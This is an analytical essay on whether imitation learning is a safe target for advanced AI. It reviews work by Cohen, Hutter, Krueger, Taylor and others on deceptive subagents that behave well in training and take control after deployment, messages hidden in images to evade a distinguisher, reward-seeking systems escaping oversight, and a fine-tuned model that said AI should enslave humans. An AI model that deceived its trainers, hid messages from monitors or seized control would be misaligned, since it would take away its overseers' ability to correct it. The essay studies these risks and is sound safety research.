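# Human Imitation as a Safe Target for Advanced AI

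## The proposal and the case for it

Imitation learning trains AI systems to act as people do. Developers record what a person or group (the demonstrator) did in many situations, and from those records a system (the imitator) learns to choose each action with the same probability as the demonstrator would. Some AI safety researchers propose that the most advanced AI should be only an imitator. They argue that people are relatively safe because they settle for good enough and hardly any of them want everyone else dead, and that a good enough copy of a person would keep those limits. Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, stated the idea bluntly in 2019 and has continued to defend it, most recently with Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind.

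The method they worry about is reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a numerical reward and training strengthens whatever actions earn the most of it, whether or not a person would choose them. The reward rarely matches what the designers want in every case. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) collect examples in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*. Researchers who rewarded a simulated humanoid for walking got a bizarre gait. Social media systems that picked links to maximize clicks got the clicks, but also affected people in ways their designers never sought. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable reinforcement learner would likely have an incentive to escape human oversight and take control of whatever delivers its reward, by force if necessary.

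Many machine learning systems already work by imitating people. In *How common is imitation?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) pointed out that object recognition systems copy the people who labeled the pictures and that translation systems copy human translators. Reinforcement learning and game-playing AI were the exceptions. Christiano worried that the copying systems might stop working as they were scaled up, and that developers would then replace them with something else.

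### Outer alignment, inner misalignment and KL divergence

Developers may choose an objective that would be bad to achieve. An objective is outer aligned if its developers would be content to see it fully achieved. The researcher Evan Hubinger's stricter definition, which *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* applies to prediction tasks, requires that all the models that perform optimally on the objective be "aligned with our goals". The trained system may also pursue something other than the objective, which is called inner misalignment. Hubinger and colleagues analyzed this failure in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They were concerned that a trained model may itself search for ways to reach some goal, and that this goal may differ from the training objective.

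Imitation looks strongest on outer alignment. A perfect imitator of a decent person does what a decent person would do, and it is hard to name a reward whose perfect maximizer we could trust as much.

To say how far an imitator is from its demonstrator, researchers use KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If H(a) is the probability that the human takes action a, and M(a) is the probability that the model gives it, then

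KL(H ‖ M) = Σ H(a) · log [ H(a) / M(a) ],

with the sum running over all possible actions. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Cohen and colleagues explain it as expected evidence. Suppose an observer sees the actions without knowing whether the human or the model produced them, and in fact it was the human. The KL divergence is how much evidence for the human the observer should expect to collect. Take a person who answers "yes" nine times in ten, and a model that flips a fair coin. The divergence is about 0.53 bits per answer.

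The order of the two distributions matters because this version penalizes a model heavily for ruling out things that people do, but very little for allowing things that people never do. A model that puts 1% of its probability on an act no human would commit, and is otherwise perfect, has a divergence of only 0.015 bits per step, yet over a hundred steps it would more likely than not commit that act at least once. A system whose case for safety rests on what it won't do therefore has to match human behavior very closely.

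### The trusted human of 2016

The proposal predates Cohen's version. In 2016 Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, made "Robust Human Imitation" one of eight research topics on an agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. They thought that writing a fully aligned objective by hand looked impossibly difficult, and that having a system learn one was not obviously better, because the learned goals might resemble the true ones but differ from them in some case that nobody had yet discovered.

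A partial remedy is to have the system stop and consult a human whenever its training data leave the right action unclear. The agenda extends this remedy by making the human's judgment the whole objective, so that the system should "do what a trusted human would have done", given some time to think. Following Christiano, Taylor and colleagues say that a system that optimized this objective correctly would lead to an outcome no worse than if the trusted human had had the AI's capabilities. This would ensure safety only to the extent that a human with those capabilities would be safe.

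Even this target is hard to state properly. A system with the goal of finding out what the human would have done could, for instance, operate on the human's brain to get a more exact answer. The question on the agenda is therefore whether anyone can define a measurable score that always goes up as the imitation gets better. In the simplest version of the problem, a system learns from a large stock of one human's past questions and answers, and has to answer a question as that human would. The problem is to find a way of training the system that guarantees, statistically, that it eventually gives good answers and keeps giving them.

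In inverse reinforcement learning, an established technique, an AI infers which reward a human seems to be pursuing and then pursues it. Taylor and colleagues doubted that this would scale safely, because it treats people as optimizers of a reward when they are often "irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral". An AI that copies human behavior directly does not need a theory of what the behavior is for.

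### Two ways to score an imitator

Jessica Taylor, the agenda's first author, compared two candidate scores in *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital.

One way to train an imitator is through a contest. The imitator produces an answer, a second system (the distinguisher) guesses whether the answer came from the imitator or the human, and the imitator earns points by fooling it. The distinguisher can easily catch gross failures. For example, if the human always solves Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't, the distinguisher only has to check the grids. But the training is only as good as the distinguisher. Taylor and colleagues note that a distinguisher that can judge grammar but not content will train an imitator to write grammatical nonsense.

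Some differences would escape even a brilliant distinguisher. In Taylor's example, a human always answers with photos of cat drawings, and an imitator sends the same sort of photo with a secret message hidden in it. In the MIRI agenda's cryptographic version, the sender encrypts the message with a third party's public key and hides it in the lowest-order bits of the image, which would normally be random. An inspector without the private key then has no effective way to detect the message, even if the inspector is more intelligent than the sender.

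Scoring the imitator by log-probability avoids the hidden messages. The imitator assigns a probability to every possible answer, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave the human's actual answer. Reserving probability for pictures with messages in them doesn't raise the score, because it leaves less for the pictures the human actually sends.

This score doesn't show how good the imitator is in absolute terms. The expected penalty per answer is the human's own unpredictability plus the KL divergence between human and model. For the coin-flipping model from the earlier example, the penalty is 1 bit per answer. About 0.47 of that comes from the person's variability and 0.53 from the model's error, but the developer sees only the total. A bad score could therefore mean that the model can't do the task, such as Sudoku, or that it perfectly models someone unpredictable, such as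 a whimsical poet. Arbital also lists a computational worry, that a task might be easy to imitate even though no efficient model can be shown to give the human's behavior a high probability.

A full copy also wastes effort on unneeded details. *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* (Taylor, writing as jessicat, 2016) considers scores that reward a match only on chosen aspects of behavior, such as the average and spread of the numbers a person writes down. It leaves open whether this is safe, since a system that doesn't do a task the way a human would may be doing it dangerously.

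### Cohen's household

Cohen's 2019 post on the Alignment Forum, *Just Imitate Humans?*, is a few paragraphs long and reads like a recipe.

1. Put a group of people in a house with a computer. They can be happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions.
2. Show them images, videos and audio files, and let them respond at the keyboard. Their keystrokes are the actions. Everything between one action and the next is an observation.
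3. Learn the household's policy, which is the rule that gives the probability of each next action after everything that has happened so far.
4. Once the policy is good enough, freeze it.
5. Run very many copies, much faster than a human thinks.

Cohen uses a maximum a posteriori estimate for the third step. The learner starts with a set of candidate policies, weighs each by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it predicted the recorded keystrokes, and keeps only the best one. The frozen policy is quick to run because only one candidate is left, particularly if the learner favored fast programs from the start. Freezing ends the search for a better policy, but the copy keeps its memory because the policy takes the whole history so far as its input.

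The argument depends heavily on two idealizations. Cohen assumes unlimited computation, while conceding that real developers would need approximations, and also assumes realizability, meaning that the candidate policies include the true one. Under these assumptions, and with enough recorded interaction, Cohen writes, "it seems to me that running this is safe". Cohen offers this as an intuition for discussion, without proof. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives formal results for a later version, in which the imitator asks the human for help when it is uncertain.

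In the comments, readers pressed Cohen on how to train such an imitator in practice. Cohen said the objective was to minimize the KL divergence from the human policy to the imitator's, and that ordinary supervised learning (training on examples with known right answers) would suffice if it approximated ideal reasoning well enough, but admitted that this was "a non-answer". Cohen first objected that scoring the imitator in a contest with a distinguisher, which tries to tell it apart from the human, would give it an incentive to take over the world and switch off the distinguisher. Cohen then withdrew the objection for current systems of this kind, because their imitator has no model of the distinguisher beyond the corrections it receives.

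These copies are meant to stop anyone from building unfriendly AI. Cohen asks whether they could form a singleton (a single body with the power to settle the world's most important decisions) or else support global coordination and "preventative policing". In *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, Cole Wyeth, another supporter, imagines a less political use, in which a faithful simulation of a human runs faster as hardware improves and works as an alignment researcher whom people have reason to trust.

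Cohen's plan depends on convincing every serious AI laboratory that running a superhuman AI is "unconscionably dangerous" and that they should stick to imitating humans. Cohen calls this task "neither trivial nor hopeless". It asks a lot of the laboratories, because one that stops at imitation gives up whatever a reinforcement learner could do beyond it. The human imitations might help with enforcement once they exist, but the laboratories would have to hold back until then.

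In the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen argues that a slightly inaccurate copy of a person would not be dangerous. Cohen accepts that a good imitator will contain something that plans toward goals, since people do, but expects this planner to be "weak, conservative, lazy, impact-sensitive", as people are. Small or moderate errors about human values would then be survivable. Modeling a person as completely indifferent to human life would be a very extreme error, and the recorded behavior would be strong evidence against it. Cohen adds that the operators could still manage the copies with incentives, as an employer does, as long as the tasks are ones humans can do.

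### The argument from the human record

The fullest defense so far is *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), published in *AI Magazine*. Cohen and Hutter's central argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took total control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human on both counts, and easy to tell from a real one. Since an advanced imitator will likely imitate humans well, they conclude that it will likely not do this.

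The argument relies on imitators becoming more like humans as they improve, whereas reinforcement learners can behave worse. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that learns a video game by maximizing its score. The more capable it is, the more likely it is to find glitches that yield huge scores, and then it stops playing the game its programmers care about. Cohen and Hutter describe the target of an imitator's optimization, being indistinguishable from humans, as "fundamentally existentially safe".

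They conclude from this that extinction would be a very surprising result of such training, so anyone who describes how it could happen should be "extremely careful in establishing the plausibility of every step". The rest of the paper examines six such accounts and rejects them all. Most involve inner misalignment, in which some part of the imitator takes control of the whole for its own ends.

Putting the burden of proof there seems fair for the objective. It is less obviously fair for the premise that an advanced imitator will imitate well, since people who believe in inner misalignment dispute that premise. Nobody has ever had the means to take total control, so the human record is much weaker evidence of what a copy would do with that opportunity. The conclusion also covers only human extinction caused by an imitator in total control. It does not rule out fraud, cruelty or anything else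 that people are known to do.

### Which present systems count

A language model in its first stage of training is close to being an imitator. Developers give it an enormous amount of text, most of it written by humans, and score it on the probability it assigned to each next piece of text. This is the same log-probability score as before, applied to written words instead of the household's keystrokes.

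Predicting text is close to imitating a person, but it is a different task. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives the examples of a scientific paper's results section and a news story about a particular day. The writers had seen the data or heard the news. A model that has to predict the same words without that information faces a harder problem than the writers did, and perhaps one that no human could solve. Cohen's household largely avoids this difficulty, because the record includes what the people saw on the screen as well as what they typed. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues also object in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that developers train these models on almost all sources of written text rather than on a single human, so there is no particular reason for their abilities to stop at any one person's level.

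The AI systems that most people use have gone through a further stage, and it takes them out of the category. Cohen and colleagues describe all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learners that their developers hold near a purely predictive base model. Training rewards the model for some result and charges it a penalty, measured in KL divergence, for straying from what the base model would have written. The penalty keeps some of the human flavor. The reward still pulls toward whatever scores best, so the argument from the human record doesn't cover the finished product. (Using a learned model of human behavior as a brake on a search for high-scoring actions is a separate proposal, quantilized imitation.)

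Cohen and Hutter want the law to make the same distinction. They ask regulators to restrict the spread of agents that plan over the long term and are "trained to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible", and not to apply the same rules to imitation learners. A regulator who took this advice would have to examine a model's entire training, because a few weeks of reinforcement learning can turn a predictor of human text into a different kind of system.

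## Whether training to imitate produces a true imitator

The argument from the human record applies only to systems that actually imitate people, and training may not produce one. David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) starts from the fact that people plan. A flexible model that learns to reproduce their decisions, with some bias toward simple explanations, should end up approximating the planning behind them. But the approximation won't be exact, and it may leave out what makes human planning safe. For example, if a person plans only so far ahead, or wants only so much of anything, the model might infer a planner without that limit. Someone who wants a comfortable retirement can leave most of the world alone, but a planner that wants as much as possible, forever, has a use for every resource and a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

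Krueger was unsure how much this matters and allowed that mistakes in copying a person may be fairly harmless. But in discussing Cohen's 2019 post, Krueger also gave a reason to expect errors in the dangerous direction, since superhuman planning is presumably simpler to describe than human planning, which has shortcuts and restrictions.

Another commenter on that post described how such a system might form. At first the model would be a collection of rules of thumb. To copy people better, it would have to become something like an agent, and the first agent to form would have values only roughly like a person's. Further training could correct those values, or it could leave them unchanged and make the agent smarter, and so better at working out what a human would do and then doing it. The commenter thought the second more likely. The result would be smarter than a human and have stranger values,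 which is the kind of system that advocates of imitation want to avoid.

### Eliminating the powerful planner

Cohen answered Krueger by treating each pairing of powerful planning with some goal as a hypothesis about the demonstrator. For most goals, a planner that strong would take over the world or do something similarly drastic. The recorded humans do nothing like this, so the data quickly rule out all these hypotheses. The data might not rule out human-like planning toward a slightly wrong goal, but Cohen doesn't expect that to cause a catastrophe.

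The elimination can be very fast. Suppose the learner initially gives the powerful planner a million times the probability of the true human policy, because the planner is simpler, but the planner hypothesis gives each recorded action half the probability that the true policy does. After twenty actions, the true policy is the more probable of the two, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. Cohen also pointed to a formal result about a learner that keeps only its most probable hypothesis. If the learner initially gives the truth any probability above zero, then with enough data its probabilities for all events, even those far in the future, become arbitrarily close to the true ones.

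Krueger called this "a very good argument" but had been imagining a neural network rather than an ideal Bayesian learner. A Bayesian learner considers all its hypotheses at once and weights them by how well they fit the data, whereas a neural network has a single set of parameters (the numbers that determine what it computes), which training adjusts a little at a time. Krueger pictured this training as a series of sudden insights with something like memorization in between. The network might first learn planning as a general explanation and only later learn planning with human heuristics and restrictions, leaving "a dangerous window of time" in between.

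The danger of this window depends on what the half-trained network can do during it. In Cohen's scheme, nobody runs the copies until the policy is frozen, so a network that plans without restraint for part of training but stops doing so before the end has probably done no harm. Trouble arises if the developers stop training too soon, or if the planner can keep training from changing it.

Cohen and Hutter later returned to Krueger's argument. In their version, doing a task optimally is a simpler idea than doing it as a human would, so an imitator may classify some of the recorded actions as optimal and then act optimally itself. They reply that the imitator has to explain all the data, and "human in most situations, but optimal in these three" is a cumbersome explanation. Even very thorough human work, such as agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, does not resemble taking over the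 world to make sure the task succeeds. If the true explanation is only a small edit away from the wrong one, they expect an advanced learner to make the edit.

I would separate two cases here, except that the paper's reply clearly wins one of them.

The evidence against a superhuman planner is overwhelming, but the evidence against Krueger's own example is weak, because a person of ordinary ability who wanted unlimited power would still spend most days answering email like everyone else. The records therefore reveal little about whether the demonstrator's ambitions have a limit, and a learner could get that wrong while predicting nearly every keystroke. The error would start to matter once the copies had opportunities that the person never had.

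The elimination argument also assumes that one of the candidates is close to the true human policy. A brain might be a very complicated hypothesis even for a network large enough to contain one. In later forum discussions, some alignment researchers argued that an agent that reasons about people from the outside, using what it knows about how they came to be the way they are, could be a simpler way to predict them. Such an agent would imitate because imitation serves its optimization. Language models at the time looked like the reverse, optimizing only because the people they imitated did, since the easy way to get them to plan was to have them imitate a human who plans. Nobody in the discussions could say at what point a stronger model would switch to the first kind of system.

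### Deceptive alignment in an imitator

A planner could keep training from changing it by being deceptively aligned, which means behaving well in training so that it can pursue its own goal later. *Risks from Learned Optimization* introduced the idea with examples involving reinforcement learning, and Cohen and Hutter describe a version for imitators.

An honest network and a deceptive one could predict the recorded actions equally well. The honest network simulates what a human might do in a given situation and outputs matching probabilities. The deceptive network contains a subagent, a part with a goal of its own, that controls the output. The subagent believes it is running on a machine on Earth, that training will alter its parameters if the output departs from what the human did, and that its output will affect the world after training. So it makes the network imitate well until deployment,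 then acts to take control. Cohen's elimination argument can't rule out the deceptive network, because both networks give the recorded actions the same probabilities.

Cohen and Hutter seem right to complain that people cite the 2019 paper for a claim about imitators when its examples show only that deception could happen in certain reinforcement learners. The paper does note that optimization might arise in "any sufficiently expressive learned system", but a system can contain an optimizer that does not represent the fact that it is in training.

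Their first counterargument is that a subagent that identifies with a program on Earth and cares what happens after training is more complicated than the argument for deception assumes. Training favors a subagent only insofar as it helps the network predict people, and for that purpose the only effects of its actions that matter are the computations they set off inside the network. The subagent never observes the network changing the outside world, so it can treat that world as a source of inputs and need not expect its surroundings to last beyond the next update. It also doesn't need a view about what it is, since present planning algorithms work without one.

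This makes the deceptive subagent less likely, but the relevant facts are still somewhere in the network, because an imitator of modern people has to predict what they write about AI, including how developers train and deploy it. The reply also does little to rule out Krueger's planner. People believe the world will last, and a system that copies their planning has to use that belief. It may well keep the belief even if it loses the human limits.

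Recent models may also have more information about their circumstances than the reply assumes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the nonprofit LawZero, cites work from 2025 and 2026 on systems that adjust their behavior when they detect that they are being evaluated, or possibly even trained. But findings about leading models don't transfer directly to pure imitators, because Cohen and colleagues classify all those models as reinforcement learners.

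Cohen and Hutter's other counterargument is that the subagent couldn't protect itself from training. The deceptive network must contain a part that works out what the human would do, which they call the subimitator. During training, the subagent's only useful job is to approve the subimitator's output. Training should therefore replace the subagent with a constant "yes" or repurpose its parameters for something useful, such as spotting exceptions. The subagent can't prevent this by choosing its outputs cleverly, because it can only approve or refuse, and refusing leads to a correction.

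A toy model helps to test this. Let the network's probability for action *a* be

P(a) = g · I(a) + (1 − g) · S(a),

where I is the subimitator's prediction, S is what the subagent would do if left to itself, and g, between 0 and 1, is the degree of approval. Good imitation pushes g to 1 in every training situation. But any change in S affects P only through the factor (1 − g), which is then zero. The data have stopped correcting the subagent's plans, and they aren't preserving them either. Whatever removes the subagent has to come from elsewhere, such as a penalty on complexity or other computations that take over its parameters. Cohen and Hutter expect both, and both are real pressures. They may be slow, though, and the developers may stop training before they have finished.

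The paper acknowledges that shared weights complicate the argument. If the network uses the same parameters in several places, the subagent may overlap with the subimitator or lie wholly inside it, and then training can't discard one without damaging the other. It argues that the subagent's separate purpose should still fade, by analogy with a network that names the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If that network is no longer trained on recordings, its ability to name artists will fade as the shared parameters specialize in pictures.

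Training could plausibly wear away a purpose unrelated to imitation, but it would preserve the machinery for planning, because the network needs it to predict people who plan. Training could remove only the part that directs this machinery to another end. Cohen and Hutter say the argument isn't decisive and that they trust arguments more when they don't depend on a network's design. Their replies together make it look unlikely that the imitator contains a scheming agent unrelated to the human, but they do much less to rule out a distorted copy of the human.

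### Four other ways an imitator might go wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 attention-director argument also involves a part with its own goal. To predict a person well, some part of the predictor must decide what to think about next, with the aim of making the prediction accurate. Control over humanity and its resources would help with most goals, so this part might seek it. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part needs some model of what its actions do. A simple model covers only the computation that leads to the prediction. A more complicated one adds ways for that computation to affect the Earth, for instance by making the hardware misbehave. The part has never experienced such an effect, so both models fit its experience and the simpler one should be favored. Knowing a great deal about the Earth isn't enough to change this, because choosing between actions also requires knowing what would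 follow from actions the part never takes. The reply is stronger here than against deceptive alignment, since the goal of making one accurate prediction ends almost at once.

Paul Christiano's 2016 argument about the universal prior raises a problem for the ideal Bayesian learner, even though that learner avoids Krueger's dangerous window. Such a learner considers every sort of explanation for its data, including that intelligent beings in another universe are broadcasting the data in the hope of influencing someone's predictor. Once the predictor gives this explanation enough weight, the beings can insert deliberate, well-timed errors that lead to an AI serving their interests. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world out of all the important and exploitable ones, and then the right place in it. They argue that a hypothesis with the same random pick but no beings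 explains the data equally well and is simpler, since otherwise we should all suspect that a demon has been feeding us our experiences. Both sides are comparing the lengths of programs that nobody has written, and Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct for the AI we will actually build.

A 2022 story by the writer Gwern Branwen suggests that an imitator might come to treat its own output as a story about an AI takeover and continue it. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author can write such a story without knowing how to take over the real world. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that anything able to simulate human means-end reasoning contains that ability. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part of the imitator that computes a plan for a simulated person has no way to carry it out.

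When Vasco Grilo posted Cohen and Hutter's preprint to a forum in April 2024, critics disputed the simple safety argument. One objected that the reason people have never taken over the world is that they couldn't, and another that some extremists would welcome mass death and make terrible demonstrators. The critics did not dispute the replies on deceptive alignment.

### Experiments on trained models

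Experiments can show whether supervised training copies a demonstrator's restraint as well as its skill. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares learners that imitate a safe teacher with learners that imitate a teacher who does the same tasks but ignores safety, in three settings. In the first, the learner controls a simple mathematical system subject to disturbances. In the second, a neural network flies a simulated quadcopter to a target while avoiding high-risk regions or coping with disturbances. In the third, a fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2 language model does customer-management tasks while avoiding risky situations and handling any risks that arise.

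The safe teacher was about as easy to imitate as the unsafe one on the training tasks, but generalizing to other tasks was considerably harder with the safe teacher in all three settings. This result can be explained without a hidden goal, since a learner can match a careful teacher throughout training without fully learning to be careful. It therefore fits Krueger's worry better than the story about deception. It also weakens Cohen and Hutter's assurance that an advanced learner will make the last small edit, because a learner can't use the training data to correct an error that doesn't show up on them.

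A different problem is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to a selection of open-ended questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broader misbehavior did not appear.

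The control suggests that the model had learned what sort of assistant would sabotage its users and generalized from that. This is closer to imitating a bad demonstrator too broadly than to deceptive inner misalignment, because the model made no effort to look good before deployment. The result is still not very reassuring for imitation, since the examples never mentioned enslaving anyone. GPT-4o had also been trained with reinforcement learning before the experiment, so it did not start as a pure imitator.

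## Whether human safety survives scale and unfamiliar situations

Suppose training produces an imitator that closely matches its demonstrator in every recorded situation and has no hidden planner inside it. Cohen's plan then uses it in situations that nobody recorded, with more copies and more speed than any person has ever had. The imitator might stop behaving like the demonstrator, because nothing in its training resembles the new situations. Or it might keep behaving exactly like the demonstrator, who might not be safe under those conditions. Better machine learning could fix the first problem, but if the demonstrator can't handle power, it would only make the imitator reproduce that flaw more faithfully.

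### How small errors compound

An imitator's actions change what it sees next, whereas a system that mislabels one photo doesn't change which photo it gets next. If an imitator trained on a careful human driver steers a little too far left, it sees the road from an angle that the driver never recorded. It is then more likely to err again, and the next error takes it further from the situations it was trained on.

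The worst case is easy to work out. Say that a task lasts T steps, and that the imitator errs with probability ε at each step while it is in situations the demonstrator would have reached. One error may throw it off course for good, so that it gets every later step wrong. The first error can come at any of T steps, with probability of at most about ε each time, and can cost up to T mistakes. The expected number of mistakes can therefore be as high as

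T × ε × T = T²ε.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that an imitator makes at most T²ε expected mistakes over a run of T steps, where ε is its error rate in the situations the human demonstrator encounters. With T = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is one mistake per run. If errors didn't compound, it would be Tε, or one mistake in a hundred runs. At 10,000 steps with the same ε, the bound is 10,000 mistakes, so the imitator could be wrong nearly all the time.

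Most errors aren't that harmful, since a driver who drifts can usually steer back. Ross and Bagnell also proposed training the imitator over several rounds of interaction, which lowers the bound to about Tε where recovery is possible. But Cohen and colleagues point out in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that all the earlier formal work assumed an environment that restarts, as if a driver got a new car after every crash. A sales representative can't restart a relationship with a client, and copies that police the world couldn't restart it after a mistake.

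An imitator can also fail from the first step in an unfamiliar situation. In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) trained imitators on pictures of small mazes and then moved the walls. The simplest method, which predicts the demonstrator's next action, reached the goal in 37% of the training mazes and 2% of the new ones. Longer training and a stronger network raised these rates to 100% and 53%. Gavenski and Rodrigues think the better network had learned more useful features of the pictures but still hadn't learned to navigate. These were small networks trained only on mazes, so the percentages are weak evidence about a model that has read much of the internet. Still, an imitator that solved every training maze failed on nearly half of the new ones, and people find mazes of this size trivial.

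### Asking the human when unsure

In the comments under *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen sketched a remedy in which the imitator never quite finishes training. Before each action, the system estimates how much it would learn from seeing a human choose. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, a human chooses. Otherwise, the system acts on its own model of the human. Cohen named the design HSIFAUH, for "Humans Stepping In For An Uncertain HSIFAUH".

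Cohen, Hutter and Nanda later replaced the estimate with a simpler rule and proved theorems about it. As in Cohen's original method, the learner gives each hypothesis about the human demonstrator's policy a starting weight and adjusts the weights to fit what the demonstrator does. The true policy's starting weight is w. At every step the learner does the following.

1. It goes down the list from the most probable hypothesis and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything above it. The threshold α is tiny, so a hypothesis has to become very implausible before the learner ignores it.
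2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it.
3. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

For example, suppose the learner has kept two hypotheses and can go left or right. One hypothesis gives left a probability of 60% and right 40%, and the other gives each 50%. The lower probabilities are 50% for left and 40% for right, which leaves a 10% chance that the learner asks. If one hypothesis gave left 100% and the other gave right 100%, the learner would always ask.

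As long as the human's true policy is among the kept hypotheses, the lowest probability that any of them assigns to an action can't be higher than the human's true probability of taking it. So when the imitator acts alone, it never does anything the human would never do. The usual KL objective gives much weaker protection because it barely penalizes such acts.

The learner would be useless if it asked forever, and unsafe if it dropped the truth from its list. Cohen and colleagues bound both risks. Writing |A| for the number of possible actions, they prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

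s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

An infinite sum can stay finite only if its terms shrink toward zero, so the learner must ask more and more rarely, though it may never stop. The true policy also provably stays among the kept hypotheses at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. If α is a thousandth of w, that probability is at least 99.9%.

The main theorem concerns bad events. Let p be the probability that some event happens within t steps if the human acts the whole time. When the imitator runs instead, the probability that the event happens while the truth stays on the kept list is at most roughly

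t²s / [log(t²s / 27p)]³,

leaving out a small correction. As p goes to zero, so does this bound, though very slowly. The theorem requires that the same action have the same effects whether the imitator or the human chose it.

### The travel agency and the worst case

Cohen and colleagues tested the learner on a toy problem. The demonstrator works for an expensive travel agency and recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each request, she answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She answers by intuition, saying yes to a given question for a given client with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With three clients and four questions, there are twelve such probabilities, which gives 3¹², or about 531,000, hypotheses about her. A client quits if the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than a hundred times better than the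 set the client wants.

With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. It asked on about 1.5% of all steps, but on about 4% of those that required a decision, because only about three steps in eight bring a request from a client. This is still a good result. The imitator was also very cautious. At step 1,000 of one run, the best-supported hypothesis gave one recommendation a probability of 0.22, but another hypothesis on the kept list gave it 0.11, so the imitator used 0.11.

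The theorems guarantee far less than this performance. With only two actions, a starting weight of 10⁻⁶ for the truth and a threshold of 10⁻⁹, s is about 5 × 10³⁴. An imitator that took one step per second could ask the human for help at every step for about 10¹⁷ times the age of the universe without exceeding the bound. The limit on bad events contains the same s, so with these numbers it is informative only if the human's own probability of such an event is zero or extremely small. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α and w disappointing and don't know whether it can be improved. They suggest recording the human for a while before the imitator starts, which would usually give the truth a much larger starting weight.

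A loose bound may not matter much if the method works well in practice. A more serious weakness is that the method assumes realizability, meaning that the true policy is among the learner's hypotheses. The learner queries the human only when its surviving hypotheses disagree. If the true policy is missing, they may all agree on the same mistake, in which case θ is zero and the learner doesn't query the human. The travel agency example couldn't reveal this problem because the hypotheses included the demonstrator's exact policy from the start.

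Cohen and colleagues concede that the assumption is infeasible in many contexts and that a computational model will never match a person exactly. They think an imitator would plausibly still be safe if its best approximation of the human rarely caused bad events, but they leave the proof to others.

If the list contained every possible program, with shorter programs weighted more heavily, it would include a program for any person whose behavior a program can reproduce. But even a policy that takes only a thousand bits to write down would start with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and a person surely takes far more bits. A practical version would probably compare several neural networks instead. Cohen and colleagues mention a 2019 experiment in which an imitator handed over control when such networks disagreed enough, and this made it more robust. But networks that learned from the same records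 may well make the same mistakes, most likely in situations that the records don't cover.

### When the person is the problem

Even a perfect version of this scheme only passes the strange situation to a human and copies what the human does. Shminux, commenting on Cohen's post, objected that people are reasonably benign only when they "do not have a lot of power or control compared to others", and that with more power they quickly turn against other people or even humanity as a whole. Shminux expected a group of powerful imitators to become a clique hostile to the actual humans.

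The cryptographer Wei Dai made a more general version of this point in 2018 in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. Machine learning systems tend to fail under distribution shift, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to hold up better. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a related essay, which describes the human as "a really badly designed AI", safe only in the sense of having passed some tests on a very narrow range of inputs. Being one of a billion copies of yourself on a computer is well outside the narrow range of everyday life.

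Dai pressed Cohen on what such a copy would be like. If asked about its childhood, it would have to produce memories of events it never lived through, and it might panic if it later realized they were false. A copy that manages other copies would have even stronger evidence that it is a copy. Another commenter added that copies would have to make plans in a world where they never get a hug, can duplicate themselves, and can think faster by adding computers.

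Cohen agreed that a copy would begin to suspect it was a copy if a real person shown the same things would. But Cohen thought this a minor worry compared with the usual ones about AI, because well-adjusted people would not kill everyone, however strange their lives became. For each such fear, Cohen suggested asking what the real humans do when the system calls them in, such as whether they wonder if they are real or try to take over the world.

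Suppose an imitator is trained on records of what the people in a household type. If a message tells these people that they are software, they will probably laugh, because they can look up from the screen and see their kitchen. An accurate imitator should give the same amused reply. If it gives a panicked one, it has stopped imitating the household and started predicting how a person would feel in the imitator's position. Whether that happens depends on how the imitator generalizes, and the records can't settle it unless someone shows the household such messages and records the replies.

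Memory causes a more practical problem. The copies run much faster than people, so a human who steps in can't have seen everything the copies have done since a human last stepped in. Cohen suggested that the human might review the last hundred actions or so. Dai concluded that even a perfect imitator would then behave like a programmer with amnesia, starting each step with only notes and a record of past actions. Cohen agreed, adding that one step could be a large chunk of a program, and gave up the idea that the copies could learn new skills from a textbook. Amnesia seems bad for judgment as well as for programming, since a manager who can't remember last week will be slow to notice that a project has gone wrong.

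### Seven billion copies

Cohen was "pretty sure" that seven billion copies would be enough to stop anyone from building dangerous AI, with one copy watching each person on Earth. Cohen thought this was more than necessary, since one copy could probably watch ten people. Even a thousand copies might be enough, but Cohen wasn't ready to defend a number that low.

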